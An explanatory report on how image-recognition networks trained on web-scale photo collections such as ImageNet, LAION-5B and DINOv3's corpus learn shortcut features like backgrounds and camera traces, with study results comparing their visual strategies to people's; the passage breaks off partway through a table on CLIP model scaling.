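# Web-scale training data and the gap between machine and human visual strategies

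## What does it mean for a network to see differently from a person?

An image-recognition network is a program that takes a photograph and returns a judgement about its content, usually the name of the main object. It learns its own rules by adjusting itself to a very large number of example photographs, nearly all from the web. On standard tests, the best of these networks now match or beat people. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) scored several hundred publicly available networks on photographs for which an earlier study had measured five people's accuracy. Of these networks, 111 (about 30%) were within the range of human accuracy, and four were above it.

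An accuracy score counts right answers but doesn't show what in the photograph led to them. A visual strategy is the evidence in an image that an observer uses to recognise something, together with the way the observer combines that evidence into a decision. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) separate the question of where the useful evidence lies from the question of how it leads to an answer. For example, two observers might both rely on a dog's face, but one might go by the fur and the other by the arrangement of eyes and nose. A network "sees differently" from a person if it uses a different strategy, whether or not it has any experience of seeing.

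### How a network learns from images

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers giving the amount of red, green and blue at each point. At a common working size of 224 by 224 pixels, there are 150,528 numbers. They pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. In a network that names objects, the last layer has one output for each category, and the category with the highest output is the answer. Training starts from random weights, so the first answers are guesses.

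Training then repeats a short cycle. The network processes a batch of images, and an error measure expresses the mismatch between its outputs and the right answers as a single number. The training program works out whether a small increase or a small decrease in each weight would lower that number, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and moves on to the next batch. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton find it very surprising that such a simple approach works so well when given large training sets and huge amounts of computation. They attribute much of the success to depth, because each layer combines the features of the layer below into more abstract ones. In this report, a feature is any measurable property of an image that a network can use to reach its answer.

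The error measure in this cycle depends only on the outputs, so any set of weights that yields the right answers scores well, whatever property of the image it responds to. The right answers also carry very little information. Bengio and colleagues point out that a label for one of *N* categories conveys at most log₂ *N* bits on average, which for 1,000 categories is just under ten bits per photograph. That is enough to name a cow, but not to also indicate which part of the picture is the cow.

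### Architectures and training tasks

Networks differ in their architecture, the way their units connect. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so each early unit responds to a small neighbourhood, and a pattern that moves produces the same response in a new place. A convolutional network won the 2012 ImageNet contest, almost halving the previous error rate, and networks of this type then dominated the field for most of a decade.

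*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the main alternative, the vision transformer. It cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. From the first layer on, the network can combine information from all the patches, however far apart they are. The design has almost no built-in knowledge of two-dimensional space, so the network has to learn even which patches are neighbours, and this requires many training images. After training on only the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, the transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. After training on JFT, a private Google collection of 303 million labelled images, the largest transformer reached 88.55% on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a big convolutional network trained on the same collection.

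The training task is a separate choice. In supervised training, the right answers are category labels. A self-supervised model learns without labels, from a task built from the images themselves. It might have to give similar outputs for two different crops of one photograph and dissimilar outputs for crops of different photographs, or fill in hidden patches. The best-known recent example is DINOv3, a vision transformer from Meta with 6.7 billion weights. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025, *DINOv3*) trained it on a mixture of whole-image and patch-level tasks. To make such a model name objects, researchers usually add a small classifier on top and train only that part with labels.

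A vision-language model learns from images together with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, the OpenAI model that set the pattern. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, whose outputs can be compared directly. Each training batch holds 32,768 images and their captions. Training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions in the batch. The finished model can sort photographs into categories it was not explicitly trained on. A user supplies the category names as text, and the model selects the name most similar to the image. In this way CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, without using any of ImageNet's training examples. Many multimodal chatbots combine a language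 model with an image network trained in a similar way.

A network's architecture and the task it is trained on can be chosen independently. Radford and colleagues used convolutional image networks in five versions of CLIP and transformers in three, so a finding about "CLIP" does not necessarily apply to transformers.

### Where the training images come from

ImageNet began as an attempt to illustrate most of the nouns in English. The full collection holds 14,197,122 images of 21,841 concepts, according to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), but most research uses a subset from an annual contest, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories, including 120 dog breeds. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* how the project gathered the images. It searched several image search engines for each noun's synonyms, then for their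 translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian to find more images. Paid online workers then voted on whether each image showed the object. Independent checkers reviewed a sample of the accepted images and judged 99.7% of them correct.

Billions of images are too many to check by hand, so the later collections do without it. For CLIP, OpenAI looked for images whose accompanying text contained any of 500,000 search terms, took up to 20,000 image-text pairs per term, and ended with 400 million. It kept the collection private. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset built in response to that secrecy. The team started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and took images with alt-text, the short description that a page holds for screen readers and for when the picture fails to load. This gave about 50 billion candidates. An existing CLIP model,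 itself trained on web data, then scored how well each text fitted its image. The team discarded every pair below a threshold, around 90% of the total, which left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English.

LAION-5B was rough, and its makers advised against using it in deployed products without careful study. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports a later estimate of 700 million duplicate images and the discovery of links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION removed 2,236 links and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion image-text pairs.

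DINOv3's training data began as about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. Siméoni and colleagues used an earlier model, DINOv2, to group the images by visual similarity, then sampled evenly across the groups so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones. That left 1,689 million images. They added Instagram images resembling those in selected research datasets, and also added some public datasets directly, including ImageNet. One training batch in ten contained only ImageNet photographs.

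| Training set | Source of the images | Number | Usual training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (contest set) | Image search engines, Flickr | 1.28 million | Name one of 1,000 categories |
| CLIP's training set | Public web sources | 400 million pairs | Match images with captions |
| LAION-5B | Web pages in Common Crawl | 5.85 billion pairs | Match images with captions |
| DINOv3 corpus | Public Instagram posts, plus research datasets | 1.69 billion, plus additions | Match crops and fill in patches, without labels |

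Every row of the table is web data, including ImageNet, which is a set of web photographs that people have checked. The source of the images and their number are therefore separate variables. From ImageNet to LAION-5B, the number grows more than four-thousandfold while the source stays broadly the same. The training task changes too, so if CLIP behaves more like a person than an ImageNet classifier does, the cause might be the extra images or the captions, and we can't determine which by comparing only these two models.

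Much of the older evidence comes from networks trained only on ImageNet. Of the 84 networks that Fel and colleagues compared with people, 50 were convolutional networks trained only on that dataset, and just six others were convolutional networks trained on extra images as well. Such results show what training on about a million web photographs with category labels can produce. Other experiments are needed to show whether billions of photographs produce the same result.

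The number of training images is also a poor description of what a network has learned from. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) went from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs from the web while holding computation fixed. Their largest model's error in naming ImageNet categories fell only from 25.6% to 24.9%, but a smaller model's accuracy at identifying where photographs of household life were taken rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. Selection can matter more than volume. In a short trial by Siméoni and colleagues, a model trained on the raw Instagram pool reached 70.1% on a test of plant and animal species, while one trained on the curated mixture reached 87.0%. More recently, *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a model trained on 161 million images picked from 2 billion,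 roughly a tenth of DINOv3's corpus. The term data diet covers the content, quality and order of the training images. These results are about accuracy, which is different from strategy.

### Equal accuracy, different strategy

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a toy problem, in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were also smaller, were always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules therefore solve the problem: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. All three give the same answers on new pictures made in the same way, so accuracy on those pictures cannot be used to distinguish them.

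People typically tell stars from moons by shape. The network had learned to use their position instead, and it fell to random guessing when the experimenters moved them to other corners. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position, so the network had made no mistake in training. The architecture also played a part, because a convolutional network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears and so could not have relied on position in this way.

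People and networks may classify real photographs equally well while using different rules, and it is not obvious what those rules are. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) reports that people and convolutional networks both score around 96% when they sort ordinary ImageNet photographs into 16 broad categories. That leaves few errors to learn from, which is why so many experiments use odd or damaged pictures. A shared strategy requires similar answers, but even identical answers would not prove one. The paper gives the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that always return the same list but get there by different steps.

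Besides comparing accuracy, researchers have four main ways to compare how networks and people see. Shape bias is how often an observer's answer follows the shape in a cue-conflict image, which combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. Researchers can also compare feature-importance maps, which show the parts of an image that matter most to the answer. People's maps come from tasks such as the online game ClickMe, in which players mark the most informative parts of a picture, while networks' maps are calculated from how much each pixel affects the answer. Error consistency measures how much two observers agree in which images they get right and wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Neural alignment measures how well the activity inside a network predicts recorded brain activity, often from monkeys, for the same images.

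A network may come close to people on one of these measurements and stay far from them on another, so "human alignment" means little without a named test. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), for example, examined shared errors by comparing people with several families of models on distorted photographs. Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like, but no model came close to the overall level of agreement among people.

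Linsley and colleagues think that the unfamiliar visual strategies of today's most accurate networks may be highly valuable in tasks such as analysing biomedical images, where the machine does not need to work as a person does. But it is hard to know when to trust such a network. People expect a picture to be hard when it is dark or blurred, or when something blocks the view, and a network with another strategy can fail on a picture that anyone would call easy. Geirhos and colleagues cite a network that recognised cows well on grass but failed when they stood elsewhere. They also cite one that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more of it than others.

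## How can web images teach a network features that people do not use?

The metal token on the X-rays is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails when conditions change. Web photographs contain many shortcuts because people habitually take, edit and describe pictures of different kinds of objects in different ways. Training adjusts a network to use any feature that lowers its error. When many features would work, the network tends to use those that are highly predictive and easy to compute from the pixels. Experiments support each of these claims, though often on small or artificial image sets. It is much less certain why people learn differently.

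### Regularities in web photographs

*Corner Cases* (2025) attributes the centred objects in classification datasets to photographers' habit of putting the subject in the middle of the frame. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found regularities in both the position and the size of objects in ImageNet, which leave a network with few training examples of other positions and sizes. This affects even convolutional networks. When the experimenters placed resized ImageNet pictures inside a larger frame, shifting or rescaling a picture by one pixel changed the network's answer about 10% of the time for pictures around 220 pixels across, and about 30% of the time for pictures around 100 pixels across. *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) found that accuracy also drops significantly as an object nears the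 edge of the image.

The strength of the centre bias varies widely between test sets. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) compared accuracy on central and off-centre crops. The largest gap was about one to five points for ImageNet, but about 25 points for ImageNet-A and 23 for ObjectNet, two test sets built to be difficult. Centring also doesn't reveal what the object is, because a regularity can become a shortcut to the label only if it differs between categories.

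Some differences between backgrounds are natural, such as the grass behind grazing cows. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Other differences come from how people collected the images. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a test for these, which Model and Shamir used in 2015 on several older object datasets. They cut a small, seemingly blank piece of background from each picture and gave a classifier only the pieces. If the classifier identifies the objects better than chance, the pictures must carry a cue unrelated to the objects. A watermark can also be such a cue if one picture agency supplies most of the photographs of some object.

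Some of these cues are invisible, such as the faint traces that camera settings and image compression leave in the pixels. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible Shortcuts* that these traces correlate with the content of the picture. About 40 million images in Re-LAION-2B, a captioned web collection, still carry data about the camera. The team sorted these images by caption into 6,238 topics and compared the camera settings. Football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, weddings differed from eyewear in aperture, and birds differed from kitchens in exposure time.

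Models like CLIP learn from captions instead of labels, so what people leave out of captions matters too. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, argue that caption writers omit whatever seems too obvious or too laborious to mention. Someone posting a picture of a crowd is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people and say that they are behind a field. The researchers searched LAION's English captions for relevant words, checked samples by hand, and estimated that only 0.1% of the captions describe a visible spatial relation, such as one object being left of another, and 1.7% give a visible count. The word "black" alone occurs in 3.2%. Extracting a property that captions rarely mention does little to lower the training error, so the network is less likely to learn to extract it.

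### From regularity to shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues classify the rules a network could learn by which images they work on. Most conceivable rules fail even on the training images. Overfitted rules work on the training images but fail on new images from the same source. A shortcut works on both and fails only on images of a different kind, where the intended rule would still work. Standard benchmarks take their test images from the same source as the training images, so they can't expose a shortcut.

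Even a perfect statistical learner would take the shortcut, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels and sees equally many of each. The background, grass or sand, indicates the right animal in 95% of the photographs. The animal's shape, as far as the network can detect it, indicates the right animal in 90%. Suppose also that the two cues are independent, so a misleading background doesn't change the chance of a misleading shape.

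The best classifier gives each cue a weight equal to its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the cue's reliability, and adds up the weights on each side. The background gets ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94 and the shape gets ln(0.90/0.10) = ln 9 = 2.20. If the two cues agree, there is nothing to decide. If they conflict, the background has the larger weight and wins every time. Counting out 1,000 photographs gives the same result:

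| Out of 1,000 training photographs | Background 95% reliable | Background 85% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues point to the right animal | 855 | 765 |
| Only the background does | 95 | 85 |
| Only the shape does | 45 | 135 |
| Neither does | 5 | 15 |
| Cue that the best classifier follows in a conflict | Background | Shape |
| Its accuracy on images like the training set | 95% | 90% |
| Its accuracy when backgrounds are random | 50% | 90% |

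When the background is 95% reliable, the classifier always gives the answer that the background suggests. It is right 95% of the time in training but only 50% of the time on photographs with random backgrounds, even though the shape would still give the right answer in 90% of them. Adding more images of the same kind does not help. Where the two cues disagree, the background is right in 95 of every thousand photographs and the shape in 45, and a billion photographs would only make the estimate of that ratio more precise. Changing the mixture does help. If the background is only 85% reliable, its weight falls to ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, below the shape's weight, and the classifier follows the shape. Its accuracy then falls by five points on images like the original training set and rises by forty on images with random backgrounds.

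The outcome is all-or-nothing only because there are two cues. A third independent cue with 80% reliability would have a weight of 1.39, and together with the shape it could outweigh the background. Real photographs contain many cues, most of them not independent, so a trained network is likely to combine several.

Stojnić and colleagues tested whether networks rely more on a cue when it correlates more strongly with the object category. They assigned one of 22 JPEG compression settings at random to each ImageNet category. They made several versions of the training set, varying the share of images that got their category's setting instead of a random one. As that share rose, the networks became better at identifying the compression setting, and the setting interfered more with their recognition of objects. Weak correlations did not noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary test images, but strong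 ones did. Accuracy rose on test images compressed by the same scheme as the training images. This is good evidence that the correlation causes the reliance, at least for this kind of cue.

The team then ran a similar test with natural web data, drawing three sets of 6.4 million image-caption pairs from Re-LAION-2B and training a CLIP-style network on each. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), the association between topic and camera settings was 0.255 in a random sample. The team raised it to 0.396 in one set and lowered it to 0.166 in another. Camera traces consistently interfered most with networks trained on the set with the strongest association, and these networks were also consistently the worst at recognising content. Interference tended to be lowest with the weakest association.

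### Predictive features that people cannot see

An adversarial example is a picture with an alteration that changes a network's answer but is too slight for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these alterations work by changing features that really do predict the label. Researchers had mostly treated adversarial examples as malfunctions before then.

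Their definitions use a two-category task in which the label *y* is +1 or −1. A feature *f* turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to average zero over the collection. The feature is useful if the product *y*·*f*(*x*) averages above zero, meaning the feature's sign tends to match the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an opponent makes the most damaging change to each image within some small limit. If the average drops below zero, the feature is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training depends only on usefulness, so it does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones.

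To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. For example, they would alter a picture of a dog imperceptibly until an existing network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They trained a new network only on these altered pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. When they picked the wrong labels at random, the network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and 87.9% on a restricted version of ImageNet, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% after normal training.

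A little visible information might have leaked into that training set, so a second version is more convincing. In this version, every picture in a category got the same wrong label (all dogs might be labeled cats), so the features a person could see were consistently matched with the wrong category. The new network still scored 43.7% and 64.4%, while guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The network must have learned something from the invisible alterations that also applies to ordinary photographs of cats.

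In another experiment, the team rebuilt the training images so that they contained mainly the features used by a network already trained to resist invisible changes. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that was much harder to fool with such changes. The vulnerability therefore comes partly from the images.

Some adversarial examples may not work through predictive features, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of weights. It is also unclear how foreign the invisible features are to human vision. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which disputes Ilyas and colleagues' 2019 account, describes them as noise with no meaning for people. But *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of them respond to small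 patterns closely linked to ones that people recognise, and others to artefacts of the dataset.

### Why an easy feature can beat a more reliable one

The cow-and-camel calculation assumes that both cues are equally easy to use, which is not true for a real network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made pictures of simple shapes, each with its own texture and colour, and let two of the three properties each predict the label perfectly. After training networks on these pictures, they checked how well a simple linear readout could recover each property from the network's internal activity. Colour was much easier to recover than shape when those two were the predictors, and shape was easier than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks. In some cases, the property that was harder to recover became even harder to recover after training, although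 it predicted the label perfectly.

They also tested an easy but less reliable feature against a hard but more reliable one, using strings of ones and zeros instead of pictures. The easy feature could be read from a weighted sum of the inputs. The hard one depended on how inputs combined, so no single input was informative. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The network relied on the hard feature when the easy one was a poor predictor, but it had already switched to the easy feature when that one matched the label only 80% of the time. A perfect statistical learner would not have switched.

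Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these two properties predictivity, or how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability, or how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They generated data in which they could vary each separately, for example by making one feature's signal stronger. They compared each network's reliance on the more available feature with that of the statistically best classifier, and called the excess shortcut bias. When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the available one. If its signal was sufficiently stronger, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers, and linear networks, which can only compute weighted sums, showed relatively little of it.

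According to the theory, an idealised two-layer network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *a* × *μ*, where *a* is the strength of the feature's signal and *μ* rises with its predictivity, from 1.04 at 85% to 1.28 at 90%. If the background and shape in the earlier example were such features, the network would again favour an 85% background over a 90% shape once the background's signal was about 24% stronger than the shape's. The derivation uses several approximations and predicts only the direction of the bias, not its size. Still, it suggests that making backgrounds slightly less reliable than shape may not be enough to make a real network favour shape.

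In images, a feature can be more available to a network simply because it is larger. Hermann and colleagues trained a convolutional network on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, in which the two colours predicted the label. The network relied too much on the larger object's colour, even when it was the less predictive of the two. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may partly explain why networks use them so readily. Size might similarly help explain their use of texture.

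Researchers tested the idea on Waterbirds, a set of pictures that combines land birds and water birds with land and water backgrounds. The bird predicted the correct label 99% of the time throughout. As they made the background more predictive, the network improved on pictures where bird and background agreed and got worse where they conflicted, far more than the best classifier would have. When they reduced the background's area, removed patches of it or took away its colour, the network classified more of the conflicting pictures correctly.

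Predictivity and availability are harder to separate outside such experiments. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's availability rose as the shortcut matched the true label more closely. Geirhos and colleagues also point to the training procedure. The usual error measure for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual way of adjusting the weights favours simple functions.

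### Why people may learn differently

Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by slight differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats turned out to be smelling the paint. People also use context, and recognise an object faster where they expect it, but they cope much better than networks when the context is missing.

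*Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) provides the most direct comparison. Adults and a convolutional network learned to sort unfamiliar figures, made of coloured patches grouped into segments, into five categories. In one set of experiments, the overall shape indicated the category in 80% of the training figures, while a second cue did so in all of them. The second cue was a coloured patch in a certain place, the colour of one segment, or the average size of the patches. All of these cues were clearly visible. The network came to rely almost entirely on the second cue, while the people relied on shape. When tested on figures with only the second cue, the people averaged between 18% and 24% correct, about what guessing would give.

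But when the second cue was the colour of the whole figure, 18 of the 25 participants used it, so people do not rely on shape in every case. They did seem unable to use certain other cues. In a further experiment, the figures had no consistent shape, and people still failed to learn the categories from a single patch or segment, even after the experimenters told a new group which kind of cue to look for. The network learned them all. Malhotra and colleagues suspect that people were held back by limits on working memory, since the task requires keeping track of several colours or positions at once. They infer this from the pattern of failures.

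The participants had also spent their lives seeing objects, and may have learned early on to attend to shape. The experimenters therefore repeated the test with a network whose earlier training had encouraged it to use shape. It still switched to the other cue when that was more predictive, even with 49 of its 50 layers frozen. This kind of pre-training does not reproduce whatever keeps people relying on shape.

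Limited eyesight is another possible reason. People can't use a pattern that they can't see, which would rule out many non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests this possibility, and also that people may be unable to take in very fine patterns spread across a whole image. This conjecture would not explain why people ignored the visible patches.

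A web photograph also lacks movement. It shows an object once, from one side, against one background. Someone who walks around a cow sees its outline change in a regular way while the background shifts behind it, and someone who picks up a cup sees it from every side. By the earlier calculation, this should make the background a less reliable guide to the object and make the three-dimensional shape easier to learn. The argument is plausible, but nobody has shown that people come to rely on shape this way.

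*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) provides evidence that seeing a scene from several positions can teach a network about shape. The study tested VGGT, a network that learns from sets of images of one scene to predict the depth of each point and the position of the camera. Each trial showed three pictures, two of one object from different angles and one of another object, and the task was to find the odd one out. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2-Large, an image model that VGGT uses as its first stage, scored 28.5. VGGT also tended to be least confident on the trials that people found hardest.

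The result concerns matching shapes, and doesn't show that VGGT would ignore a background when naming an object. Part of the gap may also come from the test's use of a different method to read out DINOv2's answers. VGGT also had depth and camera positions as training signals, which Bonnen and colleagues compare to what people get from having two eyes and sensing their own movement, but VGGT never acts on anything. So far, Linsley and colleagues have only proposed training large networks on data closer to what shapes biological vision. A child's visual experience is an obvious model for such data.

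### Would a large and varied collection cancel out the accidents?

Shortcuts may seem to be a problem of small datasets, because the peculiarities of each source should average out across billions of photographs from millions of sources.

This is correct for pure coincidences. Suppose a cue has no connection with the label in a two-category task, and so matches it half the time. In 100 photographs the match rate will typically be off by about five percentage points, which a network could mistake for a real pattern, but in a million it will be off by about 0.05 points. Scale also helps when a cue's reliability varies between sources. If backgrounds were 95% reliable in one source of cow and camel photographs and 75% reliable in another, they would be 85% reliable in an equal mixture of the two, and the best classifier would go by shape.

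But this works only if the classifier can't detect which source a photograph came from. If it can, it will be right 92.5% of the time instead of 90% by using the background for the first source and the shape for the second. It then still uses the shortcut, but only on images that look like the first source. The pneumonia network did something similar by first identifying the hospital.

Networks are very good at recognising which dataset an image came from. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) traces this test back to Torralba and Efros, who showed that even simple classifiers could tell image datasets apart. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated it with three large modern collections that were supposed to be more diverse: YFCC, CC and DataComp. A network named the right collection for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33% for guessing. This shows that size and variety have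 not erased the collections' signatures. But the collections may differ partly in their subject matter, so the score does not show that a network trained to name objects would use these signatures as shortcuts.

More data can't remove a bias that comes from a habit nearly everyone shares. If people everywhere photograph cows on grass, another billion photographs of cows will show grass just as often. Kamath and colleagues found this pattern with captions. They tested vision-language models on spatial relations, counting, negation and the order of events, and the openly available models scored an average of 54 points below people. Larger models, more training data and captions translated from other languages did not produce these skills by default. The researchers extrapolated that CLIP would need an unmanageable amount of data or number of weights to match people.

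A larger image collection can have stronger correlations between compression settings and categories. Stojnić and colleagues measured how closely the two were linked on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.047 for the ImageNet contest set and 0.067 for the much larger full collection. Both values are low, but four kinds of network were all more sensitive to compression and camera traces after training on the larger set, though the training recipes also differed slightly.

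Having enough variation in conditions matters more than the number of images. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) analyses learners that receive data from several environments, which are groups of examples in which the misleading correlations may differ. These learners look for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. If the misleading correlations do not differ detectably between environments, the stable features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. This result is theoretical, and in practice methods of this kind help only some of the time.

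More training examples might also help by making the network better at reading shape. The cow-and-camel calculation took the 90% reliability of shape as given. If the network's reading of shape improved to 96%, the weight of shape would rise to ln 24 = 3.18, enough to beat the 95% background. These experiments don't show whether this happens with natural photographs. Hermann and Lampinen used only 256 training examples when they tested the easy feature against the hard one, and Hermann and colleagues used 3,200 in their synthetic tests.

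## What shortcuts do models trained on web-scale data take?

Lapuschkin and colleagues found one of the best-known shortcuts in a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a photograph collection much smaller than ImageNet. The classifier recognised horses partly by a watermark on some of the horse pictures. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) repeated the experiment with another network, and the watermark again contributed strongly to the answer "horse". *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) found that the person riding the horse also contributed strongly. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its master's cues.

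Models trained on web-scale data take shortcuts by using backgrounds, printed text and the typical properties of familiar objects. They do this even though CLIP, for example, learned from about 300 times as many images as the ImageNet contest set contains, and a single watermark is unlikely to identify a category across the whole web.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

In early tests, CLIP seemed to have largely avoided shortcuts, because it performed much better than ImageNet classifiers on altered versions of ImageNet. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue that these test sets target the weaknesses of networks trained on ImageNet, and could miss shortcuts that a network learns from a dataset like LAION. They therefore built CounterAnimal, a test based on the weaknesses of a CLIP model.

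They collected 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They removed unclear pictures by hand and labelled the background of the rest as snow, grass, sky and so on. Then they had a CLIP model trained on 400 million LAION pairs name each animal, choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet categories. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. Photographs with the background where the model was most accurate became the "easy" group, and those with the background where it was least accurate became the "hard" group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

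The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees. Average accuracy over all the animals fell from 67.1% to 37.0%, a gap of 30 points. This gap is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the backgrounds using this model's own scores, which partly reflect chance. Two other CLIP models with the same architecture, one trained on 2 billion LAION pairs and one by OpenAI, had gaps of about 24 points. Every CLIP model in the study did worse on the hard group.

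To check whether the hard backgrounds were rare in the training data, the team retrieved the 100 images in LAION-5B that best matched each animal's name. Among the polar bears with a usable background, 17 were on snow and one was on grass. The easy background was more common for most animals, with exceptions such as Arctic foxes, of which 23 were on snow and 26 on grass.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that the gaps can't be due to background cues alone. Photographs with different backgrounds may also differ in other ways. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree may have them folded and be partly hidden by branches.

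Waterbirds removes this problem by pasting the same animals onto different backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on it. The model correctly classified 88.3% of the water birds on water but 70.1% on land. For land birds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. The background therefore affects CLIP's answers even when the animal stays the same, although this doesn't show how much of the CounterAnimal gap it explains. The background can even make the model do worse than guessing. In *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs, and it correctly identified only about 42% of the spiders shown on a beach.

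### How the choice of test set changes the gap

ImageNet classifiers generally had smaller gaps than CLIP models on CounterAnimal. Wang and colleagues checked whether this depended on how they had chosen the photographs by building a second version of the test in the same way, except that they used an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to pick the backgrounds. The table compares two vision transformers of the same size, neither of which was used to choose the photographs. Each cell gives the accuracy on the easy group, the accuracy on the hard group and the gap in points.

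| Network | Backgrounds picked with a CLIP model | Backgrounds picked with an ImageNet classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained on 2 billion LAION pairs | 73.2%, 53.2%, gap 20.0 | 68.7%, 52.1%, gap 16.5 |
| Classifier trained on ImageNet | 85.0%, 75.0%, gap 10.0 | 85.1%, 66.6%, gap 18.4 |

The CLIP model has twice the ImageNet classifier's gap on the first test and a slightly smaller gap on the second. Each kind of network looks worse on the test built from its own kind of mistake, so neither test shows which kind relies more on backgrounds overall. The two models used to select the test images also had trouble with different backgrounds. For the whiptail, a lizard, the CLIP model did best with earth in the background and worst with a person there, while the ImageNet classifier did best with water and worst with shrubs. The ImageNet classifier is more accurate throughout partly because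 it was trained on exactly these 1,000 categories, whereas CLIP had to match the pictures to category names.

These comparisons don't separate the effect of the training images from that of the training task, so Wang and colleagues also trained CLIP models further on artificial pictures in which the background colour matched the object's category 80% of the time. Training on captions made the models no more robust to a change of background colour than training on labels did, even when the captions mentioned the colour, so learning from captions is not enough to protect a model from shortcuts.

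### Does scale solve the problem?

A defender of scale could argue that the number of mistakes matters more than the gap. If a larger model recognises more polar bears on grass, it is more useful there, even if its accuracy on snow is higher still. The CounterAnimal results support this for larger models. The models in the next table all learned from the same 2 billion LAION pairs. The last column is the error rate on hard photographs divided by the error rate on easy ones.

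| CLIP model, smallest to largest | Easy | Hard | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
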